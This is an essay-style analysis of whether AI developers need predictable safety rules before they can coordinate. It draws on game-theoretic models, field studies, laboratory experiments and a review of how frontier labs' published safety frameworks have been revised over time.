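However, the lab could also build something less specialised. A facility worth 14 if the rule lasts and 9 if it does not would yield 2.5 on average if built now, and waiting would add only 0.3. Labs that cannot predict the rules could still invest in equipment that would be useful under many possible rules.

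### Norms that grew out of dealings

Field studies give reason to doubt that a rule has to exist before people can coordinate. In *Order without Law* (1991), the legal scholar Robert Ellickson examined how ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, California, dealt with damage by stray cattle. The law assigned liability differently in different parts of the county, but residents mostly ignored it. They expected the owner of the cattle to take responsibility, kept rough mental accounts of favours and harms, and used gossip against neighbours who fell too far behind. No one had written these norms down before people began to rely on them.

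The political scientist Elinor Ostrom describes a more deliberate process in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the early 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, were fighting over the best fishing spots. Members of a local cooperative experimented for about a decade before settling on a system. Each September, the fishers draw lots for named spots. They then move one spot east every day until January, and one west every day after that, so everyone gets a turn at the best spots. Anyone who takes the wrong spot will probably meet the fisher whose turn it is.

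The Alanya rule is extremely predictable, but it took ten years of trial and error to develop. This is good evidence that people can begin to coordinate before they know what the final rule will be. It also suggests that they may need a clear rule to stop fighting, since the cooperative kept looking until it found one.

Both groups had advantages that AI developers may lack. Neighbours could easily see a stray cow or a boat in the wrong place, and a failed experiment meant some lost grass or a poor catch. Developers see each other's progress only after a lag, and a failed experiment with a dangerous model could do far more harm. Ellickson also limits his theory to close-knit groups, whose norms he expects to serve their own members. A handful of labs might be close-knit enough to develop norms, but those norms could leave the public with most of the risk.

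### Why lasting rules are hard to agree on

Predictability can also make agreement harder. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models cooperation between two states in two phases. They first bargain over which of two deals to adopt. Both prefer either deal to none, but each favours a different one and holds out in the hope that the other will concede. Once one concedes, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal.

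A longer expected future helps in the second phase, because a state that cheats has more to lose. In the first phase it makes both states more stubborn. The better deal is worth more if it will last, and a patient state loses little by conceding tomorrow instead of today. If the states do not agree at once, the average delay is

*D* / [*r* × (1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *D*)],

where *D* is the gap between the two deals for each state, *r* is the rate at which the states discount the future, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are their costs of having no deal. In Fearon's example, winning the argument is 20% better than losing it and the discount rate is 10% a year. The average delay is then one year, with a 63% chance of agreement within that time. At a discount rate of 5%, the same formula gives an average of two years and a 39% chance of agreement within the first. These are the slowest equilibria, and in others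 one state may concede immediately.

Labs may face the same problem. Suppose a proposed capability threshold would cover one lab's next model but not its rival's. The first lab might accept the threshold for six months, but it has much more reason to hold out for a different one if the threshold will apply for ten years.

Trade talks seem to fit this pattern. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, negotiators made the key concessions only just before the American government's authority to negotiate ran out. Deadlines the negotiators set for themselves had little effect.

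The model partly supports the norms-first view, because the states settle their terms before they cooperate. But they have no reason to bargain seriously unless they expect that they can enforce the result. The United States and the Soviet Union had discussed a comprehensive nuclear test ban for six years, with on-site inspections a major obstacle, before they agreed in 1963 to a limited ban whose breaches each could detect without inspectors. They had a workable way to observe breaches before they agreed on terms, and restraint followed the agreement. Fearon also warns that researchers who study only serious negotiations will underestimate the enforcement problem, because states that expect cheating may never begin them.

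The main weakness of the model is that it allows only two deals. Standard bargaining models predict agreement without delay if states can propose any compromise and know each other's interests. If states don't know each other's interests, the predictions vary. Labs could easily compromise between a 14-day wait and a 90-day one, but would find it harder to compromise on whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it.

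### Exceptions and expiry dates

Parties are more willing to sign an agreement if they can temporarily get out of it. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) study escape clauses, which let a country suspend a concession without breaking the agreement. Governments in their model do not know how strongly domestic firms will press for protection in the future. In each period, a government can cooperate, defect, or use the escape clause and accept a penalty.

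The repeated prisoner's dilemma between the two labs shows why the size of the penalty matters. If a lab values the next launch 0.6 times as much as the current one, permanent rushing would lower its payoff by 3 points in present terms, so it will not rush for the usual gain of 1. If a rare emergency, such as a funding crisis, raised the gain to 6, the lab would rush, and under the grim trigger both labs would then rush forever.

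With an escape clause, the lab could rush once, accept a penalty and go back to being careful without provoking its rival. A penalty of 2 would work because it is more than the ordinary gain of 1, which would stop the lab from using the clause at every launch, and less than the 3 points the lab would lose if cooperation ended. At a penalty of 0.5, the lab would use the clause every time, and at 4 it would abandon the agreement in an emergency. These figures ignore the small effect of later emergencies, but they follow Rosendorff and Milner's logic that the penalty must be large enough to prevent routine use of the clause and small enough that parties will still use it when they need to.

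Nobody has to force the lab to pay the penalty, because future cooperation is worth more to it. But the lab's rival has to know that the lab paid. Rosendorff and Milner therefore treat the international institution as a source of information rather than an enforcer.

Rosendorff and Milner report that the main American safeguard law produced 92 cases between 1975 and 1990, and 13 industries won protection. Antidumping rules, which are usually cheaper to use, have produced more than 2,000 cases worldwide since 1970. These figures cover different countries and periods, so they only loosely support the point about price. Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses reduce the hard bargaining Fearon describes, because the initial terms no longer fix everyone's gains permanently. This seems plausible, but their formal analysis covers only two identical countries, so it leaves out most of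 the conflict over who gets the better deal.

A party may also exaggerate its emergency. In *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, Bagwell and Staiger (2005) consider governments that privately know how much political pressure they face, and find that a limit on reusing the escape clause can make them better off. A similar limit might suit AI developers, because a lab could count how often a rival had claimed a funding crisis even if it could hardly verify the claims.

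Expiry dates also protect the parties by limiting how long a bad agreement binds them. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) tests this idea on a random sample of international agreements. It finds that states use fixed terms more when they face greater uncertainty and are more averse to risk, and less when fixed terms are burdensome. In the sample for Koremenos's later book, *The Continent of International Law*, the typical agreement has a limited duration, as do just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones.

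These findings do not fit well with Rosendorff and Milner's suggestion that expiry dates and planned renegotiation are more burdensome than escape clauses, so states use them less. They fit better with Fearon's model, in which states settle sooner when a deal will matter for less time. They are also evidence that states often cooperate without fixing their obligations indefinitely, though they do not show how many of these agreements would have failed without an expiry date.

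### Clarity and credibility

A rival's promise can fail to reassure a lab because the lab does not know what was promised or does not believe the rival will do it. In *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (2012), the economists Robert Gibbons and Rebecca Henderson call these the problems of clarity and credibility. They study relational contracts, which are informal agreements that no court could enforce and that people keep because they value the relationship. At Toyota, for example, workers can pull a cord to report a problem on the assembly line. They need to know which problems justify pulling it and trust that their managers will not punish them for doing so.

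In the one-shot assurance game, a lab will be careful if it puts the chance that its rival will be careful above two-thirds. Suppose it is 90% sure that the rival will keep its word, but only 70% sure that they both understand "adequate testing" in the same way. If these chances are independent, and a rival with a laxer understanding counts as rushing, the chance that the rival will be careful is only 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, so the lab will rush. If an agreed list of tests raised the second figure to 80%, the chance would rise to 72% and the lab would be careful. The lab would also be careful if an inspector made it completely sure that the rival would keep its word, since the chance would then be 70%.

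The remedies differ, however. A fine or an embedded evaluator can make a promise more credible but does little to clarify an ambiguous one. A detailed release rule can make a promise clear, but it will not reassure a lab that expects its rival to break the rule. The norms-first answer is most persuasive when labs already trust each other's intentions but disagree about what they have agreed to do.

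Gibbons and Henderson also argue that clarity can take a long time to build, because people often learn what a promise means only by working through cases together. This helps explain why competitors found Toyota's methods hard to copy even when they could see them. It also makes it harder to write a clear release rule before cooperation begins. Labs may need to share some test results and argue about them before they know what each means by "adequate testing".

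### When procedure can replace content

Escape clauses and expiry dates make obligations less certain, but parties still know when an agreement ends or what they give up by invoking an exception. Predictable procedures like these can sometimes substitute for predictable obligations.

In the investment example, the advantage of waiting was the chance that the labs drop the rule multiplied by the loss if they do. Stable content reduces that chance, and a good procedure can reduce the loss. Suppose the labs can drop the rule only after a year's notice, and a year of use raises the facility's value in the bad case from 2 to 8. The advantage of waiting then falls from 2.4 to 0.6, even though the rule is no more likely to last. *Contracting on Time* (2005) reaches the related conclusion that a buyer and a seller can invest efficiently under a series of renegotiated fixed-term contracts, or under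 a perpetual contract that either can end with advance notice. But a court could verify the length of such a contract, whereas labs with only an informal norm would have to trust each other to give the notice.

Procedure can also deal with cases that nobody foresaw. Hadfield and Weingast's institution offers general principles or past rulings, and a recognised way to decide new cases, instead of listing every wrongful act in advance. Labs could likewise leave open which tests a future model will need, provided they agreed on who would decide.

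This works only if the parties can get a definitive ruling before they have to act, as Hadfield and Weingast assume. If a standards body took three months to rule on a new kind of test and labs released models every two months, each lab would have to rely on its own interpretation, and the original problem would return.

The range of possible decisions matters too. A lab could plan around the wait that Amodei proposes if the agency could extend it by up to 30 days, but could hardly do so if the agency could extend it by any length of time. A procedure therefore needs some limits on the decisions it allows, even if those limits are wide.

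A more serious problem arises when the party making a promise can also revise it, as AI developers can with their own safety policies. A clear revision clause lets rivals see how the promise might change, but gives them little reason to believe it will hold under pressure. In Rosendorff and Milner's terms, it may be an escape clause that developers can use with almost no penalty.

A known expiry date can itself undermine cooperation. If two labs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma know that they will stop cooperating after the tenth launch, neither has anything to lose by rushing at the tenth. They then have no reason to be careful at the ninth, and so on back to the first. Fearon gives this argument little weight, because small changes to the game, such as uncertainty about the final date, can restore cooperation. Labs that expect to renew their agreement should also be less prone to this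 unraveling, but a temporary pause with no prospect of renewal could be fragile.

Finally, revision corrects mistakes only at the next review, which is too late if nobody can undo them. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Labs could still leave the final standard for such releases undecided, but they would need one predictable rule from the start, that nobody publishes weights until the agreed body has decided.

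## Experiments and simulations

In laboratory experiments, researchers have people play games like these and pay them according to how well they do. The researchers control what each player knows and can gain, so they can usually trace a difference in behaviour to the one thing they changed. None of the experiments below changes only the stability of a rule, so they test the norms-first answer only indirectly. Several do show whether people cooperated without an agreed rule.

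### A paid race between two companies

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes the experiment most like an AI race. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each acting as a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each further round, or nine rounds on average. After each round, players saw both sides' choices, earnings, risks and positions.

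The player who was ahead at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Each round also paid up to 2.4 tokens, with more for Unsafe than for Safe. But a player who won or tied after choosing Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

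If each player chose either Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round, two Safe players would expect 59 tokens each under the 60% maximum, and two Unsafe players would expect about 27 each. An Unsafe player facing a Safe one would expect about 49, and the Safe player would expect 5. This simplified game is an assurance game, in which Safe is the better choice if the rival is more than about 68% likely to choose it too. Under the 90% maximum, the threshold drops to about 3%. Under the 10% maximum, Unsafe is always better. Real players had more options, such as choosing Unsafe once to win by half a step, and Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that this makes always choosing Safe unstable under all three maximums.

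Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often under the 90% maximum than under the 60% one, and players with a greater appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time under both maximums. In the 10% version, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%. That difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages but not in the main regressions.

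The better-known results come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 participants. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so (a coefficient of 0.607, *p* = 0.002). For a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position, this means about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. The coefficient was only 0.282 (*p* = 0.057) in the mixed-effects model that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout.

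The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step behind was associated with a higher chance of choosing Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.296, *p* = 0.048). This association was not significant when the regression left out players' first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the coefficients add up to a small association in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that all these results are associations and may not be causal.

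The experiment gave players no norm and no way to communicate, and it never changed what counted as Safe. It therefore cannot show whether a predictable rule would have made players more careful, or whether coordination requires such a rule first. But it does count against the view that observing rivals is enough for coordination. Players saw everything their rivals did, and under the 60% maximum, mutual safety was worth more than twice as much as mutual risk-taking, yet they still chose Unsafe more often than Safe.

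### Cooperating without an agreed rule

Experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma offer far more data. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) combines results from 15 papers with 2,415 participants. Participants play the dilemma in pairs, with a known chance of another round after each one. This chance has the same role as the weight *δ* that a lab puts on its next launch. When the game ends, players start another one.

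Cooperation depends heavily on incentives. In the opening round of the seventh game, 49% of players cooperated when cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14% when it could not. Nobody had given them a rule to follow, so many people can evidently cooperate without one. Even when cooperation could be an equilibrium, the cooperation rate ranged from very low to 87%, depending on the payoffs and the chance of another round.

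Dal Bó and Fréchette attribute much of this variation to strategic uncertainty, or doubt about what the other player will do. A player who cooperates with a defector loses something in the first round, and the size of that loss influences behaviour even though it doesn't affect whether cooperation is an equilibrium. Cooperation is more common when it would be the best choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to follow the grim trigger or always defect. In the seventh game, 56% cooperated when this condition held and 16% when it did not.

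The same calculation for the two labs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a careful lab gets 0 against a rushing rival, gives the following figures:

| Weight on the next launch | Chance of a grim-trigger rival needed to make care worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 11% |

At a weight of 1/3, being careful is an equilibrium, but any doubt about the rival makes rushing better. At 0.9, being careful is still worthwhile for a lab that is quite suspicious of its rival. A predictable norm should therefore help most when labs are only moderately patient. Very patient labs need little reassurance, and below 1/3 no amount of reassurance would be enough. This is an extrapolation, and Dal Bó and Fréchette found low cooperation in some games even when the 50% condition held.

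Experience also strengthens the effect that the chance of another round has on cooperation. For one set of payoffs, their estimates imply that raising this chance from about 10% to 90% increases cooperation by 14 percentage points in the first game, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth. Beginners' weak response to incentives may help explain why the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, who ran a single race, behaved the same under the 60% and 90% maximums. AI companies get some practice from successive launches, but they cannot repeat the whole race.

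A breach is also easy to recognise in these games, because each player has only two choices and sees what the other did. The games are good evidence that cooperation does not always need an announced rule, but weaker evidence about labs that have to work out whether a rival's testing was adequate.

Larger groups with more options find it harder to coordinate, even when nobody gains by cheating. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) had groups of 14 to 16 students each choose an effort level from 1 to 7. Each student's payoff rose with the lowest effort in the group and fell with their own effort. Each earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while another chose 1 earned only $0.10.

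All the players wanted everyone to choose 7, but by the tenth round 72% chose 1. Among fixed pairs, 12 out of 14 reached 7. The number of other players may explain the difference. Choosing 7 over 1 is worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that everyone else will choose 7 too. A player with one partner therefore needs to be 50% sure of that partner, while a player with 15 others who decide independently needs to be about 95% sure of each. A frontier developer is roughly in the position of a player with five others, who needs to be 87% sure of each.

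Crawford's (1991) *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* also traces the pattern to strategic uncertainty. Labs may face a similar problem if the least careful developer determines how likely a disaster is. These experiments are probably the best laboratory support for the view that norms must come first, because the players agreed on the goal and still failed to reach it. However, the pairs succeeded without a rule, and when van Huyck and colleagues removed the cost of high effort, most players in large groups chose 7 as well. Economists also disagree about how common such failures are outside these games.

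A simple announcement can sometimes be enough for players to coordinate. In a laboratory test of one-way written messages, pairs in an assurance game usually reached the better outcome when one player announced a choice before making it. Without messages, they usually settled on the less risky option. The announcements came only moments before the choices, so players may not need a long-established norm to trust an announcement. In a prisoner's dilemma, players generally announced that they would cooperate but rarely did, because they still gained by breaking their word.

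### Choosing to be punished

In other experiments, players decide whether to join a group that can punish them. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated a well-known 2006 study at seven European laboratories, this time with 1,008 participants. They played in groups of 12 for 30 rounds. Each round, they chose to join either a community with punishments and rewards or one without. They then decided how many of their 20 tokens to put into their community's common project, which multiplied the total by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members.

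With all 12 players in one community, a player gets back only 0.13 tokens for each token put into the project, so someone who gives nothing saves about 17 tokens. In the community with punishments, members can spend one token to take three from another player, so six tokens spent on punishing someone who gives nothing would cancel the gain.

By the last round, 64% to 97% of participants, depending on the laboratory, had chosen the community with punishments. Its members gave 11 to 20 tokens, while people in the other community gave 1 to 3 (ranges of laboratory averages). The original result replicated by all of the researchers' criteria in five of the seven laboratories. In Oxford and Warsaw, members of the punishing community gave more but did not earn significantly higher profits.

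No rule set out how much players should give or what deserved punishment. They worked this out as they played, which supports the enforcement-first answer. But the punishment procedure was predictable, because players knew from the start who could punish whom, when, and at what cost.

In Lo Iacono and colleagues' experiment, people who stayed out of the punishing community could not take anything from its members, whereas an AI developer that stayed out of a safety agreement could win customers from the companies inside it and cause a disaster that harmed them. The experiment therefore probably makes voluntary schemes look more robust than they would be among AI companies.

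*Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation* (2018), by Ernst Fehr and Tony Williams, reports an experiment that comes closer to testing norms themselves. Participants could move between groups with different systems of punishment and could agree on what members ought to do. Cooperation emerged quickly, with little need for costly punishment. When Fehr and Williams removed the chance to agree, punishment by other members became less efficient, and punishment by an elected judge became the dominant system.

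This is good evidence that a shared rule helps by letting a group use less punishment. It also suggests that a trusted judge can partly serve the same purpose. But it does not mean companies need a settled norm before they start coordinating, since the participants agreed on theirs during the same experiment, when they already knew punishment was available.

### Uncertain danger and uncertain rules

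An AI company may be unsure how dangerous a model is, or unsure what a safety rule requires. These problems are easy to confuse because both make a rival's behavior hard to predict, but they may need different solutions.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) study uncertainty about the danger. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip bought earned each member €0.05, but if the group bought too few to reach a threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, students proposed a group target and made individual pledges. Everyone could see these, but they were not binding.

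In one version, the students knew the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 each. In the others, they knew only that it lay within a range centred on 150, and a computer picked the exact threshold after they had bought their chips. Ten groups played each version.

| Threshold | Groups that avoided the catastrophe | Students who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
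| 145–155 | 4 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | None for certain; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

Cooperation collapses between the second and third rows because the incentives change. If the range is 10 chips wide, each extra chip within it reduces the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth €1.50 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05, and the chip costs at most €1. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip is worth only €0.80 in total. The group would still gain by buying enough chips to be safe, but each student would rather leave the last few to someone else. The game changes from an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma at a width of about 16 chips.

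Many students broke their pledges once the danger was uncertain enough, even though they knew exactly what a pledge of 16 chips meant and could compare it with what each person bought. Two labs might likewise agree on a precise list of tests and then skip some, because neither could tell whether the last month of testing made any difference. For a range of 20 chips, a fine of slightly more than €0.20 per missing chip would make buying worthwhile again, at least if the others did their share. For a range of 100 chips, the fine would have to exceed €0.80. A clear rule would then be useful because students would know from it what they would be fined for.

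When the danger was certain, by contrast, the students hardly needed a rule in advance, because dividing 150 chips by ten people gave them an obvious one. Reliable measurements of AI risk might likewise help labs agree on a safety norm, especially if they show where the threshold for disaster lies. An earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that uncertainty about the threshold destroyed cooperation, while uncertainty about the size of the loss had no such effect. AI developers may be worse off than the students, who at least knew the range of possible thresholds and the odds.

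A direct test of uncertainty about rules would keep the danger and the payoffs fixed. Researchers could take Fernández Domingos and Han's race and have players agree at the start on which kinds of development count as Safe. The definition would never change in one version, change on known dates by a known procedure in another, and change without warning in a third. In each version, players could see their rivals' choices either immediately or three rounds later.

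If developers need predictable norms first, players should act noticeably more safely under the fixed definition than under unannounced changes, even when they can see everything. If observation matters most, showing choices sooner should help more than fixing the definition. If a predictable procedure is enough, scheduled changes should do about as well as no changes.

### Students and companies

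The sums in these experiments are small. Fernández Domingos and Han paid a fixed £2 and a bonus of at most £5, so a setback cost a player a few pounds at worst. Their participants were 28 on average, and 44% were South African. A board deciding whether to delay a product worth billions will think longer and take more advice, and may also face investor pressure that no experiment of this kind recreates.

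It is therefore safer to rely on the direction of an effect than on its size. There is little reason to think that AI companies would behave unsafely 56% of the time, but it is much more plausible that they would cooperate more when they expected to keep dealing with each other, and less when being the only careful company would put them at a disadvantage. Dal Bó and Fréchette found both effects across many experiments with different instructions and participants. Fréchette separately reviewed experiments that compared students with professionals, and found that results from both groups mostly supported the same broad conclusions about economic theories.

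Cooperation should be easier in some ways for AI developers than for most of the players above, who were anonymous, because developers know who their rivals are, can talk to them for months and have reputations to protect. Other differences should make it harder. Players usually saw within minutes what others had done, so these experiments provide little evidence about how companies behave when progress stays hidden. An unsafe player in Fernández Domingos and Han's race also risked only their own winnings, while an AI company could harm people who had no part in its decision.

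### Language models and role-play

Some researchers replace the participants with language models. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Han and colleagues prompted models to act as a regulator, a developer and a user, and gave each the payoffs for its possible choices. The models tended to trust less and defect more than standard evolutionary game theory predicts. How much they trusted each other also depended on which language model the researchers used.

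*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can investigate developers and regulators, and compares language models' behaviour with theoretical predictions. It builds on an earlier theoretical finding that regulation works and developers behave safely only if users' trust in developers depends on how effective the regulators are. But when Buscemi and colleagues used language models as players, they found that conditional trust could weaken cooperation. The difference might come from the models or the prompts, and there is no obvious reason to expect real regulators to behave like the simulated ones.

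These simulations are weak evidence of how companies would behave, because language models were trained on a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma and have no money at stake. But the simulations cost little to run, so researchers could use them to try hundreds of versions of the rule-stability test before recruiting people for the most informative ones.

Participants in role-play exercises may know much more about AI. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams act as governments and AI companies, and facilitators decide the consequences of the teams' choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2025), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on the facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. It reports that races were destabilising and that international agreements often emerged during play but were hard to make robust.

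Agreements that emerge mid-race are mild evidence that rivals can start to coordinate before they have settled norms. Weak enforcement or unclear terms, among other things, could explain why these agreements were fragile, and the exercise had no comparison groups to distinguish between the explanations. The facilitators also shaped the consequences of each team's choices, so the patterns they saw may partly reflect their own views of how an AI race would unfold.

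## How stable developers' own release rules have been

In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, "Safe" meant the same thing in every round because the researchers had defined it. AI companies write their own definitions and can change them. They publish many of their rules, so anyone can check what a rival could have predicted from a rule when it was published and how long that prediction would have stayed accurate.

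### The rules and their revisions

The most detailed rules are frontier safety policies, in which a developer sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR first proposed such policies, and its report *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published one by 2025.

| Rule | What a rival could foresee | What changed, and when | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
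| GPT-2 staged release (OpenAI, February 2019) | Smaller versions would come out before larger ones, without fixed dates | Full model released in November 2019 | OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse |
| Joint deployment practices (Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, June 2022) | The firms would ban harmful uses and watch for them, but had no common test | OpenAI added its own framework in December 2023 | A gap in the study of catastrophic risk |
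| White House commitments (July 2023) | Signatories would test models beyond the current frontier before release | Signatories grew from 7 to 16 by July 2024 | The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation took over |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Each signatory would publish risk thresholds, and would not develop or deploy a model it could not keep below them | Policies fell due in February 2025, and several companies have since rewritten theirs | Each company sets and revises its own thresholds |
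| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) | Which safeguards each dangerous capability calls for | Eight revisions, the latest (3.4) in July 2026 | Rivals may not match its safeguards, and fixed lists of controls proved too rigid |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (December 2023) | Which risk levels would block a release or require safeguards first | Version 2 in April 2025; another rewrite announced in August 2026 | Sharper focus on severe risks (2025); models nearing thresholds that mostly date from 2023 (2026) |
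| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) | Which capability levels prompt extra security and release controls | February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026 (version 3.1) | More kinds of risk and a better assessment process |
| Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Meta would withhold a high-risk model and stop developing a critical-risk one | Became the Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April 2026 | Meta presented it as an update for its most advanced models |
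| xAI's Risk Management Framework (draft, February 2025) | Numerical limits, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about weapons | Final version in August 2025, three months after xAI's own deadline | xAI had called the first version a draft |

The rules have become more informative since 2019, and the companies have changed them more often. Anthropic's first version lasted almost 13 months, but after rewriting its rules in February 2026, the company revised them four more times in 19 weeks. OpenAI replaced its first framework after 16 months and announced the next rewrite 16 months later. The dates Google DeepMind lists for its framework are seven to nine months apart.

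Counting revisions exaggerates the instability, because many would hardly affect a rival's plans. For instance, version 3.2 of Anthropic's rules let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's board, request external reviews and approve the reviewers. But a few revisions changed what others could expect, and some came just before a rule would have constrained the developer.

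In 2023 Anthropic promised to define AI Safety Level 4, a higher tier of precautions, by the time it reached Level 3, but it dropped that promise in a later revision. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under Level 3 protections, without the detailed warning signs for Level 4 that it had once promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed the Level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main biological threat came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would barely affect this threat. That may well be right, but a rival that had relied on the 2023 text would have expected stricter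 precautions than the ones that applied to the first Level 3 release.

OpenAI's first framework had a persuasion category, with a Critical threshold for models that could persuade almost anyone. The 2025 version dropped the category because OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its new definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. Sixteen months after the change, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still listed harmful persuasion among the risks the framework covers, so even the trade press can miss a published change.

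xAI's numerical limits are probably the most predictable content in the table, since anyone with the same test questions could check them. They are not obviously the safest. A rule can tell rivals exactly what to expect and still ask for very little.

### From a threshold to a safeguard

OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model it finished testing in the summer of 2026, shows how a threshold works in practice.

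1. **OpenAI defines a dangerous level of capability.** A model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on them, with little or no human guidance.
2. **It attaches safeguards to the level.** Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the lower level, High, needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development as well.
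3. **It tests the model and decides how to treat doubt.** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from evaluations run over the previous few days and from expert assessments.
4. **It applies precautions while testing continues.** OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter requirements, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection of the model's weights.
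5. **It makes a final determination.** On September 1, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company designated Astra its first Critical model.
6. **It decides whether the safeguards are good enough.** An internal safety group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

A rival that had read the framework could have predicted that step 4 would follow step 3. It could not have predicted the 25-day gap between the warning and the designation, or the date, since OpenAI itself learned the result only days before. The last step is the least predictable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review from 2025, found the new version clearer but a weak commitment, because the sections on safeguards did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

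Google DeepMind's framework leaves the company similar discretion. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an outside analysis, welcomes the framework's higher security standard but finds that it still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

### A threshold that is hard to measure

Companies have trouble keeping thresholds stable partly because they do not know how to measure what they are worried about. The clearest example is Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which marks the point at which AI starts to speed up AI development dramatically. The company added it in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. After the 2026 rewrite, it clarified in April that "doubling the rate of progress" referred to AI capabilities and not to researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI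 tools were merely making up for a slowdown from other causes.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now sets out two ways to cross the threshold. In the first, models replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In the second, capabilities advance twice as fast as they otherwise would. The reasons must plausibly include automated research, and further acceleration must be likely. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold rather than 18-fold.

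In November 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. The threshold falls in the middle of that range, and Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that AI was speeding up research but that it was hard to say by how much, and he promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

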